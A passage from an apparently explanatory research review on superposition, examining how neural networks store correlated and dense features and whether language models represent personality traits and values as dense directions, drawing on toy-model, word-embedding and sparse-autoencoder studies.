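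Scherlis and colleagues also trained both kinds of network with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU activations (GeLU is a smoothed version of ReLU). In all cases, dense features went abruptly from ignored to fully represented, while rare features had a region of sharing. This region was narrower in the computing network, and capacity rose smoothly with importance within it. In the storage network, capacity stayed close to 1/2 over a wide region, presumably because the features formed antipodal pairs. With six features in three dimensions, a feature in the storage network sometimes shared capacity even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other, which did not happen in the computing network. High importance is therefore better protection against sharing for a rare trait in the computing network than in the storage network.

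The models also differ in which features overlap. Scherlis and colleagues proved that whenever the capacities add up to exactly D, the features fall into blocks at right angles to each other, and interference occurs only within a block. The small groups in the storage network are such blocks. In the quadratic network, all the features that share dimensions belong to a single large block, and each can overlap with many others.

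High kurtosis does not guarantee sharing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features. Each feature was active with probability 0.02 and had a uniform strength between −1 and 1, which gives a kurtosis of 90. With squared error, the network computed half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest. When they raised the error to the fourth power instead, or to any other exponent above 2 that they tried, the network shared its neurons and computed all 100 features about equally well. A higher exponent gives more weight to large errors, such as those from ignoring a feature entirely.

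An earlier version of this network seemed to share neurons under squared error, because its loss was lower than computing 50 features perfectly would allow. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training target. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. The threshold of 3 therefore applies to a particular task and loss. In the quadratic network, all the features contribute to a single number, while in the ReLU network each feature has its own output and error.

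Language models have many layers and different activations, so the number 3 probably does not carry over to them exactly. The rule of equal marginal benefit is more general. It holds for any measure of capacity if more capacity never hurts and every division of the space is possible. The assumption of independence is a more serious problem for traits, because the loss formula counts every product of two features as an error. If agreeable text also tends to be cheerful, the two features are active together more often than chance would predict, and the formula no longer holds.

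## What happens to features that are active together

Agreeable text is probably more cheerful than average, so a network that represents both traits will often have both features active on the same tokens. In experiments, training moves the directions of co-active features apart in some networks, because features only interfere when they are active together. In other networks, it moves them closer, because cheerfulness is evidence of agreeableness and an overlap lets the network use that evidence. Which effect occurs depends on the available space, on how strongly training penalises large weights, and on how much of the variation in the data lies along a few shared axes.

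### Two correlated traits

Let a be the agreeableness of a text and b its cheerfulness, both measured from their averages and scaled to have a variance of 1, with correlation r. The same information can be written on two new axes:

shared axis: (a + b)/√2, with variance 1 + r

contrast: (a − b)/√2, with variance 1 − r

The sum a + b has variance 2 + 2r, and the difference a − b has variance 2 − 2r. At a correlation r of 0.5, the shared axis, a + b, therefore accounts for three quarters of the total variance. Statisticians call the axis with the most variance the first principal component, and principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the leading components and discards the rest.

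A linear network with one dimension for both traits also keeps the shared axis and loses the contrast. Its best estimate of either trait is (a + b)/2. This estimate accounts for a share (R²) of each trait's variance equal to (1 + r)/2, which is 60% at a correlation of 0.2, 75% at 0.5 and 90% at 0.8. Both estimates can therefore look quite good even though the network has no information about how the traits differ. For example, a letter of condolence is agreeable but not cheerful, while a gleeful insult is the reverse. If each text is as far above average on one trait as it is below average on the other, both are at zero on the shared axis, and the network cannot tell them apart.

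A network can lose the contrast between two traits even when it has as many dimensions as traits. Suppose it has two dimensions and must also store an unrelated feature with a variance of 0.6. At r = 0.5, the traits' shared axis has a variance of 1.5 and their contrast has a variance of 0.5. If errors on all the features matter equally, the network keeps the shared axis and the unrelated feature and drops the contrast. The more positively correlated the traits are, the less variance another feature needs to displace their contrast. For negatively correlated traits, such as caution and boldness, the contrast has the larger variance, so the network drops the shared axis first.

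### Keeping co-active features apart

This calculation leaves out the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues tested correlated features in their ReLU network by making sets of features switch on and off together, with each active feature taking its own random value between 0 and 1. They give the example of an image classifier in which fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together, as do corners, windows and doors. They also made anticorrelated sets, in which at most one feature could be active at a time.

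*Toy Models of Superposition* summarises the results as an order of preference. If there is room, the network gives features that are active together directions at right angles. If there isn't, it places them side by side, with a positive overlap. If there is too little room even for that, it merges them and stores only their principal component. Anticorrelated features tend to end up in opposite directions.

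The simplest case had four features, in two co-active pairs, and two dimensions. The network put the members of each pair at right angles, so each feature shared its line with a feature from the other pair. The loss formulas for antipodal features show why. Two opposed features of equal importance cause an average loss of 1/3 when both are active. If each pair is active with probability p, independently of the other, the expected loss per line is p²/3 when the opposed features come from different pairs and p/3 when they come from the same pair. At a density of p = 0.05, the second loss is 20 times the first.

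With three co-active pairs in two dimensions, the six features formed a hexagon with the members of each pair next to each other. Right angles within every pair were no longer the best arrangement. According to Elhage and colleagues, six independent features would not form a hexagon in this network.

When two features are always active together, a positive overlap between their directions causes less error than a negative one. If the directions are 60 degrees apart, each feature's reading includes half of the other's value. The readings are then too high, but slightly shortening the vectors corrects much of the excess and lowers the average squared error for an active feature to about 0.018. At 120 degrees, the overlap is the same size but negative, so it can push an active feature's reading below zero, where the ReLU sets it to zero. Even with the best vector length, the error is then about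 0.041.

The experiment most relevant to a large model represented two sets of ten co-active features in ten dimensions. Within each set, the ten directions were nearly at right angles, although the 20 features together were in superposition. Elhage and colleagues call this a local almost-orthogonal basis. When only one set is active, the network behaves almost as if it had no superposition. If real networks do the same, interference would mostly come from features that seldom appear together. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of marine biology and abstract algebra, which can reuse the same dimensions because context makes clear which is meant.

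A trait that is active through most of a text is active alongside the features for recipes, contracts and football, which are rarely active with one another. If features that are active together are kept at right angles, recipes and contracts could share dimensions, but the trait would have to be at right angles to both. A persistent trait would therefore get close to its own dimension, as the calculations for dense features also predicted. But the ten dimensions in the experiment were exactly enough for one set of features, and a language model would need enough dimensions for all the features active at the same time as the trait.

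In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) found the same separation in a different task. Their network received evidence for several classes, compressed it into fewer dimensions than there were classes, and had to name the class with the most evidence. When inputs for two classes always activated together, training put their directions at right angles and left the other angles free. When the classes instead formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together, this fixed the order of the directions around the circle.

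Stevinson and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points for each condition and compared the angles between the same features in every pair of networks. With six classes and two dimensions, the average correlation between these sets of angles was 0.18 for independent inputs, 0.47 for paired inputs and 0.92 for the ring. With 90 classes and 30 dimensions, the figures were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80. The geometry is therefore far more predictable when features are co-active across the whole set than when they are co-active only in isolated pairs.

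They interpret all this as interference avoidance, but only the right angles in the paired condition directly support that reading. A high correlation between networks means that they arrange features similarly, but that arrangement could also put co-active features close together. The task also favours separation, because when two paired classes are both active, the answer often depends on which has more evidence, and merging them would remove that contrast. Separating cheerfulness from agreeableness would be similarly useful in a model whose task depends on whether a reply should be more cheerful than agreeable, but not in one that only has to sound generally pleasant.

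### When the directions merge

Elhage and colleagues studied merging with three co-active pairs in a plane, where they varied the density of all six features.

| Density of the features | Arrangement after training |
|---|---|
| Up to about 0.05 | No pair merged; the six features form a hexagon |
| About 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| About 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| About 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
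| About 0.5 and above | Equivalent to PCA |

When a pair is merged, the network stores (a + b)/√2 in a single direction and drops (a − b)/√2. The ranges are approximate and apply only to this network, but their order makes sense. When the pairs are rare, two of them are seldom active at once, so six separate directions in a plane cause few errors. As density rises, different pairs are active together more often, and merging the members of each pair leaves more room between the pairs.

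The case of two features and one dimension shows how much co-activation changes the balance. For equally important features that always switch on together, with independent values between 0 and 1, the expected losses are

antipodal pair: p/3

dimension dedicated to one feature: p/3 − p²/4

merged pair: p/12

Merging has the lowest loss at every density below 1, and at low densities its loss is a quarter of that of the other two arrangements. If the features were independent, the antipodal pair would have the lowest loss at any density below 4/7. Rare activation therefore favours separate directions for independent features, but not for co-active features that share one dimension.

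Training can also merge co-active features temporarily. In a network with two sets of three co-active features and three dimensions, Elhage and colleagues observed that training first reached a solution like PCA and then moved to a better one. The features often ended up as an octahedron, with features from the same set at right angles to each other and each feature opposite one from the other set. Differences between co-active features may therefore appear late in training, after the network has learned what they have in common.

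### Overlap that improves the reading

When a network merges two features, it gives up one axis to save space. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) argues that overlap between correlated features can also make the readings more accurate, an effect it calls constructive interference. Four of the paper's five authors also wrote the work on interference avoidance, which leaves open whether networks suppress interference or use it.

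Their network has the same form as the one Elhage and colleagues trained, so the reading of feature i is again its own signal, ‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ, plus interference from the other features. If the features are independent, this interference carries no information about xᵢ and the network has to remove it, but if they are correlated, the other features carry information about xᵢ, so the interference can supply part of the correct answer.

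In the extreme case, two features always have the same value x. If both are represented by the same vector, with squared length 1/2, the reading of either feature is x/2 from its own signal plus x/2 of interference from the other, which adds up to exactly the correct value x.

The same thing happens with many features if all their variation fits into the m dimensions of the hidden layer. For a linear network, Prieto and colleagues show that the interference on feature i is then

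(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)xᵢ

This is exactly the part of the value that the feature's own signal leaves out. Such data are called low-rank, meaning that a few axes account for all the variation in many more features. Real text is only approximately low-rank, so some interference remains as error. The ReLU and a negative bias can remove some of this error, and the two mechanisms can work together in one network.

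Constructive interference also lets the network use smaller weights. A network that stores d features separately and filters out the interference gives each feature a vector of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about d. In the best linear solution with m dimensions, the squared lengths add up to m. With 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, the average squared length is 0.1, and if the data are perfectly low-rank, other features supply nine tenths of a feature's reading on average. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared lengths, so it pushes the network towards shared directions, especially when m is much smaller than d.

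### Ten thousand words in a narrow layer

Prieto and colleagues tested the idea on real text without having to guess what the features were. They treated each of the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common function words, as a feature. Each input was a bag of words, which recorded only which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, not their order. The network had to compress and reproduce about 1.6 million of these inputs. The words had the frequencies and correlations of ordinary writing, whereas Elhage and colleagues had to choose those of their features by hand.

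In a layer of 1,000 dimensions, the ReLU network's vectors for the months of the year formed a circle in calendar order. This arrangement matches how the months occur together. January appears near February and December more often than near August, and the main axes of this pattern also arrange the months in calendar order. No two months' vectors were at right angles, but a separate linear decoder, without a ReLU, still recovered the months with an R² of 0.98. Prieto and colleagues call this kind of overlap linear superposition.

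That result alone does not prove that the overlap helps, because the linear decoder for the months could learn any readout directions and so could have compensated for the overlap. Garg and colleagues prove that even two features with almost the same direction can have accurate linear readouts if the vectors can be any length. If all lengths are close to 1, storage and readout directions have to line up, and different features have to be nearly at right angles.

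The word "Beatles" provides more direct evidence. When it was the only word in the input, the network hardly reproduced it. In real passages, "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had R² values above 0.5. The surrounding words improved the reading for 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles". Related words raised the reading, and a negative bias kept it low when those words appeared without "Beatles".

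"Christmas" was common enough to have a longer vector, but its reading on its own was still only 0.2, when the correct value was 1. "December" raised the reading. A passage that listed all twelve months did not trigger "Christmas" by mistake, because the contributions from months on opposite sides of the circle nearly cancelled. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, the context helped in every test passage that contained the word.

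However, this makes the network read words poorly in unusual settings. If a language model stored agreeableness in the same way, it might read the trait accurately in cheerful text but underestimate it in a stern but considerate letter. Average accuracy over typical texts would hide this problem.

With a layer of 800 dimensions, the network gave the 522 most frequent words directions that overlapped with those of other words, but a linear decoder could still recover them with an R² of at least 0.5. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with the ReLU. The network presumably recovered most of the remaining words, about 5,400, poorly by either method. If traits behave like words, a simple linear readout should be able to recover a trait that is active very often, even if its direction is not at right angles to the others.

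Related words formed clusters even among the words that the network stored poorly (R² below 0.3). The network had learned roughly where a word belonged, but it could not recover whether that particular word was present. So finding a trait direction close to those of related traits is weak evidence that the model represents the trait accurately.

The results do not seem to depend on one dataset or one type of network. The clusters appeared again with a different collection of web text, along with a circle for the days of the week. They also appeared in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, although Prieto and colleagues trained it to list the words in the text so far rather than predict the next one.

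### Space, weight decay and low-rank data

Prieto and colleagues produced both kinds of arrangement in a single experiment by changing only the number of dimensions. They generated twelve artificial features correlated like the months of an idealised calendar, where neighbouring months tend to be active together. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as PCA would. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in antipodal pairs. With twelve, each feature had its own dimension.

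In the word experiments too, clusters of related words were distinct at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800. As the layer grew wider, the months approached right angles to one another, while the Roman numerals, which are rarer, still overlapped clearly in an ordered arrangement. Frequent features got more room first, as in the experiments with independent features.

Weight decay delayed the separation, and adding it at 800 dimensions brought the clusters back. This seems to conflict with *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, where stronger weight decay made networks represent fewer features and so reduced superposition, but the features in that work were independent. A network with independent features can only reduce its weights by dropping some features or representing them badly. If the features are correlated, it can shorten all the vectors and let their overlap make up for part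 of the lost length. Weight decay therefore reduces packing overlap and can increase correlational overlap. Language models are commonly trained with weight decay, so its effect on correlated features is probably the more relevant one for traits.

Differences in the rank of the correlations explain most of the remaining disagreement. Elhage and colleagues used isolated pairs of features. Three such pairs have three shared axes and three contrasts. At a density of 0.05, the two members of a pair have a correlation of 0.74, which still leaves 13% of the pair's variance on the contrast. A plane cannot hold all three shared axes, and PCA gives both members of a pair the same position. In the calendar data, two axes describe most of the pattern for all twelve months, and each month has a different position on them. When correlations are this low-rank, a few dimensions can hold many related features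 without completely merging any two.

When Prieto and colleagues made passages longer by combining more lines into each input, more words were active at once. The word data also became more low-rank, with fewer axes needed to explain 95% of the variation, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of what the ReLU network did. Constructive interference increased with density, whereas in the theory of independent features, higher density only makes interference worse. A trait that persists through a whole document resembles the long-passage case. If its variation largely follows a few broad axes, such as how friendly or formal the text is, it could share directions with little harmful interference despite being dense. If it varies independently of everything else, the earlier prediction applies, and it should get a dedicated dimension.

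Prieto and colleagues have no complete mathematical account of which mechanism wins under given conditions.

### Overlap that remains when there is enough space

In all these networks, correlational overlap disappears once they have a dimension for every feature, because their only task is to copy their input. A network does this best when all its features are at right angles to each other, however strongly the features are correlated.

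Models that learn from the company words keep behave differently. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embeddings, in which a simple model gives each word a vector based on how often it appears near other words. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and PᵢPⱼ the probability expected by chance. These models learn the main axes of a table with the entries

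Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

If there are enough dimensions and the table has no negative eigenvalues, the dot product of the vectors for words i and j is exactly Mᵢⱼ. It is 0 when the two words appear together as often as chance predicts, which puts their vectors at right angles, and 2/3 when they appear together twice as often as chance predicts. Adding dimensions reproduces these overlaps more precisely rather than removing them.

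The two kinds of model therefore make different predictions about traits. If a language model mainly has to keep its features apart, the overlap between agreeableness and cheerfulness should shrink as models get wider. If its directions reflect which words and contexts go together, the overlap should settle at a level set by the training text. Karkada and colleagues found that the shapes they derived for months and historical years closely match those in large language models. This favours the second prediction for such concepts, but the result may not carry over to personality.

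At moderate embedding sizes, the months also stayed arranged in a circle when the researchers deleted every sentence containing two months. Many other words vary with the time of year, and they were enough to put the months in order. Karkada and colleagues prove that the arrangement is robust in this way when a hidden variable, here the season, influences many words at once. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the mathematics from regular spacing on a line or circle to much more general symmetries.

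Agreeableness and cheerfulness could therefore have similar directions even if no sentence in the training text expressed both, as long as each appeared with the same exclamation marks, thanks and compliments. Counting how often two traits are active on the same token would miss this part of the correlation.

### Evidence from a trained language model

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to extract about 16,000 features from one layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted how often features were active in the same blocks of 256 tokens. They then grouped the features by co-activation alone and checked whether features in the same group also pointed in similar directions.

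Groups of features based on co-activation matched groups based on direction far more than chance would allow, with agreement 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled labels. For example, features for code and mathematics formed one region, and features for English prose formed another. This is the opposite of what we would expect if co-active features were spread as far apart as possible. But the finding is about large groups. Thousands of features can all lean slightly in a common direction while each pair is nearly at right angles, so these regions could still contain local almost-orthogonal bases.

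Some of the overlap may also come from the sparse autoencoder. In *Feature Hedging* (2025), Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from two features with directions at right angles, and trained an autoencoder that could represent only one of them. When the features were independent, the autoencoder found the correct direction. When the second feature was active on 20% of the inputs where the first was active and 10% of the inputs where it wasn't, the autoencoder mixed some of the second feature into its direction for the first, unless a strong penalty on activity prevented this. An autoencoder with room for both features recovered them correctly.

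Chanin and colleagues then measured the effect in Gemma-2-2b. It became much weaker as they widened the autoencoder from 128 to 65,536 features, but it never vanished. They expect nearly all autoencoders for language models to have the problem, because the autoencoders are almost certainly too narrow and almost all features are correlated with something. The mixing could account for part of the pattern Li and colleagues found, but nobody has established how much. Two trait directions from the same autoencoder may overlap even if the model's own directions for those traits are at right angles.

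### Features that detect and features that measure

Orderly geometry also has sources other than correlations. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features from value-coding features. A presence-coding feature records whether something, such as the word "cat", is there, and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle, which a linear readout recovers.

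Value-coding features can form circles and maps even if no two inputs are correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the compass direction from one city to another, using the 1,000 largest American cities. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than any other two. The network still learned the cities' coordinates, because it could solve the task by subtracting one position from another. A linear readout fitted on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98.

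To check that the network used these coordinates, they removed everything else from its representation of the cities. Accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. When they removed the coordinates and kept the rest, accuracy fell to 22%. A network that added numbers on a 113-hour clock gave similar results, with a circle instead of a map.

Toy models of superposition mostly use presence-coding, in which zero means a feature is absent. Traits may fit value-coding better. A score of 50 out of 100 for extraversion is then a position on a line, and we don't need to decide whether the trait is active. Density loses much of its meaning for such a feature, but its variance, its correlation with other traits, and the calculation with a shared axis and a contrast are all still well defined.

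This distinction affects how to interpret patterns among trait or value directions. If a model's directions for Schwartz's ten values formed a circle, the circle might reflect which values people express together, or a calculation the model uses to compare motives. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the geometry matches actual co-activation. The geometry of the months does, but the cities had no co-activation to match. The check is harder to apply to human values because text about them would probably contain both correlations and comparisons.

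Scaling a value-coding feature also changes which value it represents, whereas doubling a presence-coding feature plausibly makes "cat" more strongly present. For example, doubling a cosine of 0.4 gives the cosine of a different angle, and doubling 0.8 gives a number that is not the cosine of any angle. If a trait is value-coded, a strong edit could likewise move it to a level that never occurred in training, where its effect on the text is hard to predict even if its direction overlaps with no other trait.

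## Are traits and values dense features?

Most of the predictions about traits rest on the assumption that a language model represents these traits nearly all the time. But this assumption covers three different situations, and superposition theory predicts that the model stores traits differently in each.

### Tracked, occasional and constant traits

A model might estimate at every token how agreeable the writer is, and revise the estimate as the text goes on. Agreeableness would then be a tracked trait, which is dense and varies in level, so the model would have to store it.

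The model might instead represent agreeableness only where it helps to predict the next words. A reply to a complaint gives a writer many chances to be agreeable or disagreeable, while a list of ingredients gives almost none. The agreeableness feature would then be sparse even if the writer were always agreeable. Features for many values are probably sparse too, since Schwartz holds that values influence action when they are relevant.

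Finally, the text might always show the trait at the same level, as when an assistant is equally polite in every reply. A constant trait is as dense as a feature can be, but it has no variation for the model to represent. In the toy network, a bias of 0.8 exactly reproduces a feature that always has the value 0.8, so the feature's vector can have length zero. For the linear version of the network, Prieto and colleagues note that the best bias adds the part of the features' averages that the directions miss. The dimensions then only have to represent deviations from the average. A language model has no separate bias for politeness, but its weights can favour polite words at every token in much the same way.

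The loss from leaving a feature out therefore depends on how much the feature varies. Suppose politeness is either on (1) or off (0), and the network always outputs the feature's average value. The expected squared error is 0.25 if politeness is on for half of all tokens, and about 0.05 if it is on for either 95% or 5% of them. Leaving politeness out adds the same small error in the last two cases, even though its density is very different.

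### Many characters or one

A language model first learns by predicting text from a vast number of writers. Post-training then teaches it to answer as one character, the assistant. A trait that the model tracks because it varies among those writers can be nearly constant in the assistant's answers.

Suppose that, on an invented agreeableness scale from 0 to 100, writers' average levels have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each writer's level varies around their own average with a standard deviation of 5. The total variance across all writers is then 10² + 5² = 125. Within text by a single writer, the variance is 25, a fifth of the total.

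In practice the variance should fall less than this, because an assistant also reads its users' messages and sometimes plays other characters. If the assistant never changed, its traits would change only when the speaker did, so politeness, caution and patience would all switch on together at the start of each reply. The theory predicts that features this closely correlated merge, here into a single direction for "the assistant is speaking".

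In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found something similar in three post-trained models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as a jester or an oracle, and asked it the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each role's answers. Between 4 and 19 principal components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance among these averages. The largest component ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators and consultants. The default assistant was almost at one end of this component, but well inside the range of the roles on the next nine.

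When Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 240 traits, the largest component again separated traits people expect of an assistant (conscientious, methodical, calm) from traits that developers discourage (flippant, mercurial, bitter). Merging would produce such an axis, but post-training probably did not create this one. The role components of Gemma 2 27B's base model, the version before post-training, were nearly identical to those of the post-trained model. The base model had presumably learned them from the characters in its training text.

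The assistant also varied. In 18,777 replies to ordinary chat messages, the role components accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. Some of this may be variation in topic or style along the same axes. In simulated conversations, however, the content of the user's latest message predicted how assistant-like the next reply would be, with an R² between 0.53 and 0.77. The models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. A trait may therefore be nearly constant in an assistant that only writes code, but vary enough to be tracked in one that people also confide in.

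Lu and colleagues averaged over whole replies, so their results can't show whether the model represents a trait at every token or strongly at a few.

### A two-sided trait fills the whole line

In the antipodal pairs that Elhage and colleagues describe, each feature uses only half of a line. A trait such as agreeableness may need both halves, with positive activations for agreeable text and negative ones for disagreeable text.

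Let the trait t be always active and spread evenly between −1 and 1, and place a rare feature x in the opposite direction on the same line. The activation is h = t − x, and the readout for the rare feature is ReLU(x − t). If the trait is at 0.8 and the rare feature is absent, the readout is correctly 0. If the trait is at −0.6, the readout is 0.6, although the rare feature is still absent.

Averaged over all levels of the trait, the squared false reading is 1/6. If the rare feature had a density of 0.01 and the network ignored it, the loss would be about 0.01/3, 50 times smaller. A bias of −1 would remove the false readings, but the true reading would also be zero whenever the trait was at or above its average.

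The earlier result was that a rare feature should share a line with an equally important dense feature that has only positive values. The result reverses for a trait that can be positive or negative, because sharing its line causes errors on about half of all tokens, whether or not the rare feature is present.

One can also treat agreeableness and disagreeableness as two one-sided features that are never active at the same time. They are then ideal for an antipodal pair, since they can't interfere with each other. The pair uses both halves of its line, leaving neither free for a third feature.

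The argument doesn't apply to every trait or value. A text may appeal to security or not mention it, and not mentioning it isn't the opposite of appealing to it. If the model represents security as a quantity that starts at zero, another feature can use the other half of the line. The argument also only rules out sharing a whole line, so a two-sided trait could still overlap slightly with many features at other angles. Under the kurtosis condition, however, a trait with evenly spread levels should not do that either.

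### Dense latents in Gemma 2 2B

The best evidence about dense features in a trained language model comes from sparse autoencoders. Researchers train these to activate only a few of their units, called latents, at a time, yet some latents are active on a large share of tokens. For years it was unclear whether these dense latents reflected something in the language model or were a defect of the method.

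Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied such latents mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They counted a latent as dense if it was active on more than a tenth of all tokens. To find the source of the dense latents, they removed the subspace spanned by these latents from the model's last-layer activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoder still learned dense latents. Training for longer did not reduce their number. The dense latents therefore seem to reflect a dense subspace in the model itself rather than an artifact of training the autoencoder.

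Most dense latents came in opposed pairs. For each latent, Sun and colleagues looked for a partner with nearly opposite weights, both where the autoencoder reads the activations and where it rebuilds them. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens had an almost exact opposite. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and with a second type of autoencoder.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, explains these pairs with the case of a single variable. The latents can't be negative, so the autoencoder has to measure the variable from some starting point, and the best one is the median. If the variable is at its lowest value more than half the time, the median is that lowest value, and one latent covers everything above it. Otherwise the autoencoder needs one latent for values above the median and an opposite one for values below. Each is then active on at most half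 of the tokens, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that no latent exceeded 50%. The pairs disappeared when they used an autoencoder whose latents can be negative.

The three kinds of trait should therefore appear differently in an autoencoder's latents. A tracked trait, such as agreeableness, should appear as two opposed latents, one for agreeable text and one for disagreeable text, each active on up to half of all tokens. An occasional trait should appear as one or more latents that are rarely active. A constant trait should not appear as a latent, because the autoencoder's bias can represent it.

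### No class for personality

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents that they could explain into six classes:

- Position latents follow how far a token is from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence.
- Context-binding latents stay active over long stretches and follow the current main idea.
- Nullspace latents lie in directions with little direct effect on which word comes next. Some of them regulate how certain the model's prediction is.
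- Alphabet latents favour or suppress next tokens that start with a particular letter.
- Meaningful-word latents distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words.
- PCA latents reconstruct the largest principal component of the activations.

None of these is a personality trait or a value. The context-binding latents come closest, because they persist through a passage as a disposition would. But their meaning changes from text to text. One opposed pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and had another language model judge which of the two ideas the new text resembled. For the pairs with the strongest effects, the judge was undecided in 2 to 5% of cases when it saw examples from the same document, and in 53 to 80% when it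 saw examples from other documents. A trait direction is useful to developers only if it means the same thing in every text. A model could still use latents of this kind to track how a particular writer behaves, without having a fixed direction for agreeableness.

None of the six classes covers personality, but this is only weak evidence that no trait is dense. More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained, and a latent for agreeableness would have been among them, because the tests that define the classes concern positions, letters, parts of speech and the like. Sun and colleagues also note that dense latents are active together so often that the autoencoder may find the right subspace but the wrong directions within it. A single latent could then mix two traits. Some dense latents may also be noisy collections of sparse features.

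The experiment with the removed subspace is also limited as evidence about personality because it used the last layer. Nullspace latents make up 40% of the dense latents there and alphabet latents another 20%, and both help choose the next token. If a model tracks traits, one would expect to find them in the middle layers. Sun and colleagues found a dense subspace that stays much the same from layer 10 to layer 22, but they didn't repeat the retraining experiment on it.

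A trait that is dense in the model could also look sparse in an autoencoder, because the autoencoder can split it into several latents. Dorrell proves that in the best solution, no latent is active only on inputs where another latent is also active. If an autoencoder had one latent for "dog" and one for "labrador", it could lower its loss by replacing them with separate latents for labradors and for other dogs. Likewise, if every compliment is also agreeable text, a wide autoencoder should have separate latents for compliments, thanks and apologies, each active fairly rarely, instead of a general latent for agreeableness.

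The opposite error, mistaking an artifact for a trait, is also possible. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that in many models a few enormous activation values put nearly all the variance on one direction. An autoencoder can reconstruct this direction from many different sets of latents, and it learns a different set in each training run. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in a second run. Gemma 2 2B is much less affected, with counterparts for 87% of its top 50, so the main results of Sun and colleagues are probably unaffected. In GPT-2 or Qwen 2.5 7B, researchers should check whether a latent that looks dense and important has a counterpart in a second autoencoder before calling it a trait.

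Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) also provides a little evidence from a post-trained assistant, the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It describes the ten most frequently active of 30 million features extracted from the model. The researchers had plausible interpretations for six of the ten, and many concern tokenization or grammar, such as newlines, commas and likely ends of sentences. They were surprised that such broad features survived, because an autoencoder-like tool with 30 million features could have divided them into narrower ones. Their tool imitates the computations in the model's layers and doesn't reconstruct its activations, which may be why they found no opposed pairs. Ten features are too few to rule out dense trait features, because a trait active on 15% of tokens could be dense and still be far from the top ten.

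### How often trait features are active

The simplest test would be to run a model on varied text and count how often its trait features are active. Nobody seems to have published such a count for traits, and probably nobody has for values either.

*Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) does the first half of this step. It uses an autoencoder for layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to find latents that promote or suppress each trait, ranking them by the difference in their average activation between contrasting sets of text. But an average combines how often a latent is active with how strongly, so a latent active on 2% of tokens with a strength of 10 has the same average as one active on 40% with a strength of 0.5. The method also can't find a constant trait, because a latent that is equally active in both sets has a difference of zero.

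The closest experiment concerns emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, derived directions for 171 emotions from stories Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about characters who felt them. They averaged activations over nearly the whole story, but the directions were most active in the parts that revealed or expressed the emotion. Averaging can therefore produce a good direction for a feature that is only occasionally active.

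Sofroniew and colleagues then looked for a direction that tracks a speaker's emotional state at every token, even when the speaker hides it or talks about something else. They trained a classifier on such dialogues to pick the speaker's emotion from 15 options. On new dialogues from the same sources, it was right 39 to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for random guessing. But it responded very weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages with the strongest responses had little emotional content. They concluded that the classifier had probably learned peculiarities of the training dialogues.

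They suggest that the model might keep such a state in a form that no direction at the current token reveals. A language model's attention mechanism lets each token look up information stored at earlier tokens, so the model could record once that a speaker is upset and retrieve this only when it affects the next words. If it treats traits the same way, the feature for a lasting disposition would be active only occasionally. The model may need information about the writer's character at every token, but it doesn't have to carry a copy of that information at each one.

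Emotions change faster than traits, so a model has less reason to represent an emotion permanently. The same experiments also hint at something steadier, because the direction for "loving" became much more active just before the assistant answered in all eight scenarios where the user's mood contrasted with the expected reply. This happened even when the user had complained about a useless response. But the model uses the same emotion directions for any speaker, including invented characters. If trait directions work the same way, they keep varying in a post-trained model, because its users differ in character even if the assistant's character stays the same.

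### The space budget

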